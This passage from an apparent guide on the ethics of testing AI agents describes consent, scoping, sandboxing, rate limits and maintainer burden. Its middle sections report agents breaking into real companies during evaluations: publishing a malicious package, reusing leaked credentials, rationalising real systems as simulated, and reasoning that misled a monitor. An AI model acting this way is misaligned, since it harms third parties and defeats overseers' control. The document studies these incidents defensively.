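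In the interviews, operators explained that an outsider can't tell what a request will set off. One said, "you never know what kind of business workflow you're going to trigger". A large scan can raise a company's cloud bill or set off alarms that an outside security firm charges to investigate. Operators objected most to researchers who deliberately put a service at risk, or who leak or manipulate users' private information. But many accepted some risk from researchers, because criminals scan their servers anyway and don't report what they find.

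Almost all the interviewed operators would still prefer that researchers ask or inform them first. Since this is impractical at scale, Hantke and colleagues propose that a trusted third party review each study beforehand, assign it time slots and publish a list of current scans with contact details. Operators who notice odd traffic could then look it up. With such a system, the number of comfortable operators in the survey rose from 69 to 84, and the number of uncomfortable ones fell from 39 to 15.

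The survey is useful evidence for implied consent, though security-minded operators were probably more likely to answer it. A majority cannot consent for the rest, and a scan of the whole web would include the third of operators who were uncomfortable. An AI company should be especially careful about relying on these figures, because the operators were judging academics who used a fixed method. One ethics committee member thought that "fuzzing random stuff", or sending systems arbitrary input to see what breaks, was always wrong. An agent that tries one thing after another on an unfamiliar server may be doing something similar.

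### Why a consent list fails for agents

An operator can accept or refuse a scan because the researcher can describe it. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems to find their weaknesses, are difficult to describe because they are indeterminate in three ways.

An AI agent may act differently on every run and may make up its stated reasons afterwards. Even if evaluators ask permission from every site they expect it to visit, it may contact others.

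The impact of these agents also can't be determined in advance. A developer whose program exploits one known flaw can warn the owners of the affected software before releasing it, but an agent isn't built around any one flaw, so its developer has no particular owner to warn. Outsiders could also use a prompt injection to direct the agent to attack another site, whose owner nobody had identified as at risk. Even an operator who has been identified can't give properly informed consent, because the evaluator can't tell her what the agent might do.

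Finally, researchers who publish an agent can't know who will use it. Hacking once took long training, during which people also learned the profession's ethics. Now someone with neither the training nor the ethics can run a capable agent. Users can also replace the language model inside a published agent with a stronger one without involving the agent's author. A company's consent to a test by one careful team doesn't cover the next person who downloads the agent. This matters less if a laboratory doesn't release its agent.

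Happe and colleagues acknowledge that each of these properties has appeared in earlier security tools. Metasploit, for example, gave many more people access to working exploits, but its operators still chose the targets, and its set of attacks was limited. A limit of one kind could make up for the lack of another. They think agents are the first offensive tools to lack all three limits at once.

The evaluator can restore some of the limits by first establishing who has consented and to what, and then restricting the agent to that, instead of predicting whom the agent will affect and then seeking their consent. Two recent studies did this in quite different ways.

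### A network whose owner agreed

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had a large research university's permission to test its computer science networks, which held about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten professionals took part, along with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new system in which a supervising agent assigns work to other agents. ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

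The agreement allowed the agents to attack only the machines on the approved list, not other parts of the university or its cloud providers. The researchers also ruled out anything that could cause an outage, permanently damage data, lock people out of their accounts or trick them into giving up information. A team member watched every agent session and could end it by killing the process, shutting down the machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT department also watched the network for problems. The researchers observed no activity outside these limits.

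The university gave informed consent for its own systems and, in effect, proxy consent for the students and staff who use them. It was a good proxy because its IT staff knew the machines and would have had to deal with any damage. The university also benefited, since its staff fixed every vulnerability before the paper appeared.

Lin and colleagues' results come from one network, with mostly Unix-based machines and the university's own security rules. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results show little about whether an agent could get past alert defenders. Participants had up to ten hours of active work over four days, while most penetration tests take one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues had too few participants to test the differences statistically. The ban on tricking people also ruled out phishing, which they list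 among the common causes of real breaches.

### An agent that stopped before the form was sent

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had no agreement with the sites they studied, so they let their agent do much less. California law lets residents ask companies what personal data they hold. The audit checked the request process at 456 data brokers, which trade in such data, for dark patterns. These are designs that mislead or obstruct users, such as a link that promises one thing and leads to another.

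The agent found each broker's instructions, opened the request form and explored its fields, but never submitted it, so no employee had to process a false request. The agent also sent no personal data and worked slowly. When a site blocked it with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or other bot detection, the researchers recorded a failure instead of trying to get around the block. They did not disguise the agent or switch its internet address to avoid detection.

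This is a reasonable use of implied consent, because the brokers publish the forms for people to use and would expect some visitors to read them and leave without finishing. If a site blocks programs, the operator has made it fairly clear that an agent is unwelcome, and implied consent no longer applies.

The agent completed the process at 81% of the sites. Security barriers accounted for 25.8% of the failures, so the study lost roughly 5% of its sites by respecting them. Browser crashes, complicated forms and other technical problems caused most of the rest. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that covert methods could have reached more sites and given more representative data. Brokers that put up barriers against programs may also put them up against people, so leaving out their sites may make the audit underestimate how common dark patterns are.

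Stopping before submission limited the audit more, because the researchers could not see what happens afterwards, such as whether a broker answers the request or first demands further proof of identity. To find out, they would have to send requests that the brokers' employees must handle, and they could no longer assume that those employees would agree.

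## Setting the scope and making it hold

The data-broker audit stayed within what the brokers would expect because the researchers had decided beforehand that the agent would never submit a form. That decision was part of the agent's scope, meaning the systems it may touch and the actions it may take. An evaluator has to tell the agent its scope and set up the test so that the agent can't do much damage if it misreads or ignores that scope.

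### What to tell the agent

Suppose a restaurant has agreed to receive test bookings from an agent on Monday afternoons. A scope statement for this test needs five parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | The booking site of this restaurant, at this exact web address |
| Permitted actions | Read any page; make and cancel up to five bookings under the name provided |
| Forbidden actions | Do not contact staff, pay a deposit or open accounts elsewhere; treat anything not listed as permitted as forbidden |
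| If the task looks impossible | Stop, use the exit command and explain what went wrong; there is no penalty |
| The environment | The restaurant is real, its staff know about the test, and the site also holds other diners' bookings |

A scanner's target list can be much shorter than an AI agent's, because a scanner sends only one kind of packet and needs no rule against actions such as paying a deposit.

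A penetration tester's rules of engagement are a closer match. The client and the tester agree in writing which systems the tester may attack, by what methods and at what hours, and whom to call if something breaks. The university that let Lin and colleagues test agents on its network set rules of this kind. But such rules rely on the tester's common sense. A professional who discovers that another firm has the same name as the client will phone the client, and one who can't get in will say so in the final report. An agent may have nobody to phone, and its training may have taught it to keep trying, so its scope statement has to spell out what a professional would take for granted.

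A list of targets is not enough if the agent has tools that reach beyond them. AISI's instructions to agents in its July tests listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how they were allowed to use their internet access (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI thinks the missing explanation may have contributed to this behavior.

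Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in each prompt. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. The claim would then be false, and an agent that believed it could conclude that any website it reached was part of the exercise.

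However, an instruction alone doesn't explain how to interpret an open connection. The team could add that the test is supposed to be offline, and that the agent should stop and report any connection it finds.

### Three incidents in offline exercises

Anthropic wrote its August rules after the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. All three happened in capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several AI developers. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic also did not say which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the hidden string.

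In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. In four runs, Claude used basic techniques to break into the real business's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

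Opus 4.7 recognized that the business was real. It carried on because it assumed that anything with the right name that it could reach from the exercise was part of it. For its September assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with added clues and measured how often Claude still acted against the real site.

| What Anthropic added | Claude only read pages or data | Claude went further |
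|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message to Claude prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that Claude had no permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the business was real made little, since Claude already knew that. A clear list of permitted targets might well have prevented this incident.

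One of Claude Mythos 5's tasks included a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package did not exist, so Claude decided to publish a malicious one under that name. To register with PyPI it needed an email account, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for the number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

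The malicious package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them. Even so, one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to access the company's live database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the machines' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. When the scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

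Anthropic does not know whether Irregular intended agents to solve the task by publishing a package, but considers it plausible. If so, the range needed its own imitation of PyPI, because otherwise an agent could use the intended method and still harm strangers.

The remaining incident involved an internal research model. Partway through the task, the evaluation software shut down the target machine because someone had configured it to run for only 24 hours. While searching for its target, the model reached the internet. After lengthy testing to determine whether the internet was real, it concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed that machines near its own target belonged to other competitors, and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

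In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. The September replays make this look more like luck. When replayed from the moment it had recognized the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

The September assessment also covers the incident that the July search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort because the task had become impossible, but a configuration error had disabled the exit command. It tried to quit seven more times. It also kept looking for a way to continue, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It only briefly considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise.

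### Was it the setup or the model?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic had told Claude something false, and Claude had "arguably reasonably" believed it.

By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

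The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this about only 1% of its actions during the run. Anthropic also replayed the point at which Claude was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Claude acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But Claude took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence.

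When Mythos 5 was told plainly that a server was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Describing the environment truthfully can therefore change what an agent does, but hints may not be enough.

Other models often behaved differently when Anthropic put them in the same position. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 chose to publish the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5 held back every time, so the flawed setup cannot be the whole explanation. But when Anthropic placed Opus 5 in the research model's transcript, just before that model attacked neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost always went ahead with the attack.

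The September reading has better support than the July one because it draws on experiments as well as on Claude's own explanations. But Anthropic was studying its own models, relied heavily on AI graders to score the results, and considered its attempts to look inside the models inconclusive. It has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. This is compatible with its criticism of the models, because a more careful agent would have left the outside companies alone even with an open connection.

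The operational failure matters more for the evaluator's duties to outsiders. A team tests an unreleased model because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave, so it can't rely on the model's good judgement as a safeguard. Finding out that the model is reckless is useful, but the team should have designed the test so that the model couldn't access a stranger's database.

### Other developers, the same partner

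Models from three other developers also broke into outside systems during tests with Irregular. OpenAI reported in August that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that a Meta model had exploited a third party's security flaw during an evaluation. Irregular described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

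In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Google did not consider the model's behaviour misaligned. Google's judgement was more lenient than Anthropic's September view of Claude, but Gemini also behaved better than Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying its target as real.

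Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the evaluation partner's account. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but its check missed a little-known domain. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It doesn't consider any particular model's behaviour notable, because the site lacked common security practices and most leading models could easily exploit it.

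Irregular also points out that the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. This may still be consistent with Anthropic's finding that none of its prompts stated what was in scope, because telling an agent where to find its target does not tell it that everywhere else is off limits.

A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. In an ordinary penetration test, the client and the tester work from the same rules of engagement. Here, Anthropic wrote a prompt for an offline exercise, but Irregular supplied a range that was online. Someone comparing the prompt with the range's network settings could have noticed the contradiction before any agent did. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers.

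### Why the prompt is not enough

An agent may follow a scope statement at first and later stop following it. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder to deal only with systems explicitly named in the task into the Mythos 5 transcript, near the points where Claude took harmful actions. When the reminder was the last thing Claude had read, Claude stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When three of Claude's own turns came after the reminder, the figure fell to 40%. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have been far back in the transcript.

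Claude was already misbehaving when it got these reminders, so a scope stated at the start might work better. Anthropic also ran simulations in which the task had a stated scope but could only be solved outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. Still, an evaluator should assume some agents will ignore the scope, and should use other checks to limit the consequences.

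### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

A domain name that is free when a team designs an exercise may belong to someone by the time an agent runs it. Irregular therefore recommends checking names again before each run. A team can avoid these checks by using names that nobody can register. RFC 2606, published in 1999, reserves several endings, including .test and .example, as well as the full names example.com, example.net and example.org. An exercise involving a fictional restaurant could use bistro.example, for instance.

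RFC 5737 (2010) reserves three blocks of 256 IP addresses for documentation, including 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. Network operators should filter out traffic to these addresses, so the addresses are safe to use in an exercise's mock emails and manuals. They are not intended for working machines, which would use private addresses instead. Routers on the public internet do not carry traffic to private addresses either, but a private address used in the exercise may also belong to a real machine on the team's own network.

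Reserved names can't stop an agent from searching the web for "bistro" and attacking whatever it finds. In one of Irregular's runs, a model strayed to a website whose name was only somewhat similar to the target's. Reserved names also wouldn't have kept Mythos 5 away from PyPI or the research model away from its neighbours, and they may make it obvious to the agent that it is in a test. A team that needs a realistic name could register one itself, so that it would at least own the site most likely to be attacked by mistake.

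### Limits that the network enforces

A firewall applies the same rule to an agent's thousandth action as to its first. Anthropic now wants cyber evaluations to run by default in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach them.

These limits have to cover every machine in the exercise. The internal research model got online through its target machines, which had internet access, so a block on the agent's own machine would not have been enough. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) recommends that evaluators list all the tools, credentials and outbound paths available to an agent, and test those paths before the run.

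Network limits fail if the agent finds an unknown flaw in the barrier. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment this way and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Network limits also don't control what the agent does on a site it may visit. A firewall can confine an agent to one restaurant's booking page, but it can't block the agent from booking every table while still letting it book a table for two.

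A monitor has to compare the agent's actions with the scope while the test is running to catch misconduct on permitted sites. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, said he was concerned that Anthropic's tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). Anthropic now requires its evaluation partners to monitor tests in real time.

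An agent's stated reasoning may mislead an AI monitor, however. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, designed to review transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The real-time filter that Anthropic built before restarting its evaluations caught the behaviour reliably.

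### Testing the boundary before launch

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were online, and a simple connectivity test might have revealed this. In such a test, the team has each machine in the exercise try to contact an outside server that the team controls before launch. If the server receives anything, the team doesn't start the run.

Anthropic also asks its partners to run a harder test. The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely. The team cuts off the internet for this test and ideally puts the sandbox inside a second one.

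A connectivity test covers only the routes someone thought to try. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so a test from its starting position might have found nothing wrong. The result can also go out of date if someone changes a setting, which is why Anthropic wants partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. Even a model that tries to escape and fails gives limited reassurance, because it might succeed on another attempt and an evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

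### A task that the agent can finish or abandon

Agents that can't reach their goal tend to look for other targets. This happened after Opus 4.7 failed against its intended target, the research model lost its target, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own. Before launch, someone should solve the task using only the permitted targets and actions. A tester who followed Claude's route in the Mythos 5 exercise would have had to open a real PyPI account, and could have asked for an imitation registry instead.

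Solving the task once shows only that it worked that time. It would not have revealed the 24-hour shutdown unless the tester had taken more than a day, and it could not have prevented the early Opus 4.6 from cutting off its own target. During long runs, the team should check regularly that the target is still reachable and pause the agent if it isn't. A task can also be solvable in principle but too hard for the agent attempting it, and the agent may find it difficult to tell such a task from an impossible one.

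The agent needs an acceptable way to give up in all these cases. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with one change to its instructions, which now let Claude end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to believe that the environment had failed. Claude quit within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target was gone. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real. The team should therefore explain the exit in the opening instructions. It should also test the exit command before launch, since the early Opus 4.6 had one that did not work.

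Giving an agent an easy way to quit may make it look less capable than it is, because it could abandon a hard task that it would eventually have solved. The team can check each reason the agent gives for quitting against the state of the environment, and repeat the runs in which nothing had failed.

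## Limiting the load on machines and on people

An agent can keep to its permitted targets and actions and still do harm by repeating an action too often. A restaurant that lets an agent read its booking pages has not agreed to a thousand visits a minute, and volunteers who welcome bug reports have not agreed to read 200 of them in a few days. Internet measurement researchers know how to limit the load on machines but have less experience of limiting the load on people, because the packets they send rarely create anything for a person to read.

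### How a scanner spreads its packets

At full speed, the program ZMap (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) probes about 3.7 billion addresses in 45 minutes, or roughly 1.4 million packets a second. It visits addresses in random order because, in numerical order, a university with 65,536 consecutive addresses would receive all its packets within about a twentieth of a second. With random ordering, a block of 256 neighbouring addresses receives its 256 packets about 10.6 seconds apart. Each packet is 40 bytes, so the block gets less than four bytes a second.

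ZMap can scan each address once without storing a list of the ones it has tried. It picks a prime number *p* slightly larger than the number of possible addresses, then repeatedly multiplies the current number by a fixed number *g* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *p*. With a suitable *g*, the sequence reaches every number from 1 to *p* − 1 once before it repeats. For example, if *p* is 7 and *g* is 3, the sequence runs 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and returns to 1. The program skips any number that doesn't match an address it should scan.

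Random order doesn't help when many addresses lead to the same machine. One researcher interviewed by Amin and colleagues knocked out a misconfigured router this way. A router behind a million addresses would receive about 370 packets a second during a 45-minute scan, whatever the order. Researchers can reduce this risk by capping the traffic to each network. They can also start slowly, for instance at a hundredth of the planned rate, and speed up only if networks keep responding and nobody complains.

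For their regular surveys, Durumeric and colleagues spread each scan over 12 hours and 64 source addresses, so that each block of 256 addresses received a packet about every 169 seconds. They wanted to set off fewer false alarms without hiding from administrators who would want to know about the scan. When they tested rates from 1,000 to 1.4 million packets a second, the share of machines that answered did not depend on the rate, so scanning slowly took longer but did not reduce the data they collected.

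### Why agents concentrate their load

An agent may send far more traffic to a single machine than a scanner, which spreads its traffic over many. Suppose a team runs 100 agents at once, all trying to book a table on the same restaurant's site, and each sends 30 requests a minute. One agent alone would look like a visitor browsing quickly, but together they send the site 50 requests a second. ZMap, a scanner, sends one packet to a block of 256 addresses every 10.6 seconds. In that time, the agents send 530 requests to one site.

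Each request from an agent takes more work to answer than a network probe, which only checks whether a machine accepts a connection. A search for a free restaurant table, for example, makes the site query its database. If the agent uses a browser, opening one page can trigger dozens of further requests for images and scripts.

Retries add load when a site is already struggling. If the agents' browsing tool automatically repeats each failed request twice, a site that stops answering will receive up to 150 requests a second instead of 50. The agents may also decide to keep trying, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the test with Irregular. The team can't calculate the total load in advance, because it depends on how often the agents get stuck.

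### A shared budget for each target

The team should limit the total requests that all its runs send to each target, because if it only limits each agent separately, the load still grows with every agent it adds. It can enforce this by routing all the agents' traffic through one gateway that counts the requests to each target and delays any over the limit.

A common way to limit the rate of requests is a token bucket. The gateway adds tokens to a bucket at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token, and if none are left, the request has to wait. If the gateway adds a token every two seconds and the bucket holds ten, the site can receive at most 10 + *t*/2 requests in any period of *t* seconds. That is 40 in a minute, whether the team runs one agent or 100.

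The request budget should cover everything that would fail together. If several restaurants' websites share one server, for example, they should share one budget. Retries and image downloads count toward it, and the team shouldn't reset the count when a run crashes or a colleague starts testing another model.

If the operator has agreed to the test, the team can ask her how much traffic is acceptable. Otherwise it can base a limit on the site's normal traffic. Suppose the restaurant's site gets 2,000 page views a day and the team limits itself to 5% of that, or 100 page views a day. If the 100 agents together requested 50 pages a second, they would reach the limit in two seconds and match a normal day's traffic in 40. If each run needs 60 pages, the full test of 100 runs needs 6,000 page views and would take 60 days within the limit. The team might settle for ten runs over six days, or save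 a copy of the site and test on that.

The 5% is a judgement, not an established standard, and some targets can tolerate much less. Happe and colleagues warn that even an ordinary vulnerability scanner can have catastrophic effects on delicate power plant equipment, so the budget there should be zero unless the owner has agreed. If a website publishes a minimum delay between automated requests, the team should keep to it even if its own budget allows faster requests. The gateway should also slow down when the site takes longer to respond or returns errors, in case the team's estimate was wrong.

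### What happened to cURL's maintainers

Limiting the number of requests an agent makes does little to protect the people who read what it sends, because a bug report that takes only a few packets to deliver may take someone hours to check.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded the networking tool cURL, explained in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report occupies three or four members of the project's seven-person team for 30 minutes to three hours each. Stenberg works on cURL full time, but most of his colleagues don't. Some have only about three hours a week for it, so one bad report can use up all the time a volunteer has for the project that week.

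The cURL project began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities in 2019 and had spent over $90,000 on 81 of them by July 2025. Roughly a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", or worthless reports generated with AI. In one week that December, the project received twelve reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and confirmed none (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2025).

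Report quality recovered after cURL stopped paying for reports in early 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed was back to 15–16% after dropping to 5% in 2025. Ending the payments may have discouraged people from submitting guesses for money. Better AI tools probably mattered more, because maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

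However, cURL was also receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. For every 100 reports in 2025, about five were vulnerabilities. At twice the volume and a 15% confirmation rate, 30 out of 200 are. The team therefore has about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and announce, and it has to turn down 170 reports instead of 95. Many of those 170 describe real bugs, which need work too.

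Later in 2026, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report was arriving each day and that he spent almost all his time on them. His wife had become worried about his working hours for the first time. The project then refused all vulnerability reports for July, a break Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Within days the maintainers felt relieved and returned to reviewing new features and improving neglected code. No emergency occurred, although Stenberg acknowledged in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The break suggests that the reports had been displacing other useful work.

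### Pull requests and GitHub's limits

Maintainers also have to read pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software, for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number stayed at five or fewer until mid-2025, then rose to a peak of 342 in May 2026.

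Maintainers accepted only 11 (0.6%) of the 1,786 pull requests labeled as slop. In a study from before AI coding tools, maintainers accepted about 85% of pull requests. The comparison is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, since maintainers are unlikely to accept a change they have labeled as slop. Raskin and colleagues' results are better evidence about the burden on maintainers. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours, often without any stated reason. The typical one added 33 lines and touched two files, so maintainers couldn't have recognized it as slop from its size.

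Only 13.9% of the pull request authors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the others may not have used AI, because maintainers can mistake a beginner's work for a machine's. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample. The search found 76 affected projects, which is a minimum because it missed any project that closes suspected AI pull requests without labelling them.

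GitHub has responded by giving maintainers more control over submissions. In February 2026 it began letting them turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, and it later added a similar option for issues, where people report bugs (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). In June, GitHub (2026) let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Anyone at the limit must close one or have one accepted before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count toward the limit. Since August, an organization can set one limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

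GitHub lets projects limit each user to a set number of open pull requests, from 1 to 1,000. Edouard Choinière set the limit at 20 for GRASS, an open-source mapping program, to stop a flood from a single user without bothering regular contributors (Choinière, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026).

Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the limit of the person using it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. This resembles a budget shared across runs, since using more agents doesn't raise the person's limit. But the limit applies to each user separately, and most of the 1,074 authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample had opened only one flagged pull request. GitHub also acknowledges that a limit within one project doesn't stop a person from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects. An evaluator should therefore cap submissions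 to each project across all the accounts its agents use, and also cap total submissions across all projects.

### A backlog of real flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of its findings. The security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of the 37,966 findings in the ledger, only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

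Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of about 0.6%, but this is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that VulnCheck counted 4,866 further findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers. On that basis, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings they received. The German site KIberblick also checked the analysis, in *Glasswing* (2026), and found that Anthropic's figures support only part of VulnCheck's criticism. It noted that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software.

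By 30 November, Anthropic was reporting 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The total is close to VulnCheck's count of flaws sent to maintainers, so known fixes seem to have nearly tripled in about four weeks, though some of the increase may be older fixes that Anthropic had missed. Almost 4,500 reports still had no confirmed fix.

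Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) identified human capacity to check and fix flaws as the bottleneck, and mentioned that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, instead of the usual 90 days. A project that received three such reports at once and spent two weeks on each in turn would miss the deadline for the third.

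### What 200 submissions cost

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can find and report bugs by letting it send 200 unsolicited reports to open-source projects. If one person spends 20 minutes on each, the projects lose about 67 hours. At cURL, where several people read each report, the loss would be much greater.

| Time spent on each report | Cost of 200 reports |
|---|---|
| One person for 20 minutes | 67 hours |
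| Three people for 30 minutes each (low estimate for cURL) | 300 hours |
| Four people for three hours each (high estimate for cURL) | 2,400 hours |

The evaluator can budget volunteers' time as it would requests. If a project's volunteers have ten hours a week between them and the evaluator decides to use no more than 5% of that, it can use 30 minutes a week. That is enough for one report that takes 20 minutes to review, so sending all 200 to the same project would take almost four years. It would be better for the evaluator to have its own staff grade the reports, or to pay experienced maintainers to do it. Whether the recipients know they are part of a test is a separate ethical question.

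### Do good reports repay the time?

Maintainers often do benefit from good reports, as an evaluator might point out. Stenberg credited AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in cURL over eight to ten months. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for flaws, found one of cURL's worst vulnerabilities in years. The flaw could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg argues that maintainers would betray their users by ignoring real vulnerabilities just because AI found them.

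Whether a batch of reports is worth reading depends partly on what share are valid. If each report takes *c* minutes to check and a share *p* are valid, each valid report has to be worth at least *c*/*p* minutes of the maintainers' time, plus the time needed to fix the flaw. With 20-minute checks, *c*/*p* is about 6.7 hours when 5% are valid and 2.2 hours when 15% are. A serious vulnerability is easily worth that much time, but a bug that appears only with a combination of options that nobody would use may not be.

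Even if a batch of reports is worthwhile overall, it may be more than the recipients can handle. In November 2026, after a maintainer had enrolled cURL in the program, OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. A handful of maintainers had to do the work, mostly for the benefit of cURL's many users. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. He passed the reports to his colleagues over several days to ease the load, but the sender could have spaced them out. When he wrote, the team had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs, and he was considering whether cURL should stay in the program if the findings remained so minor.

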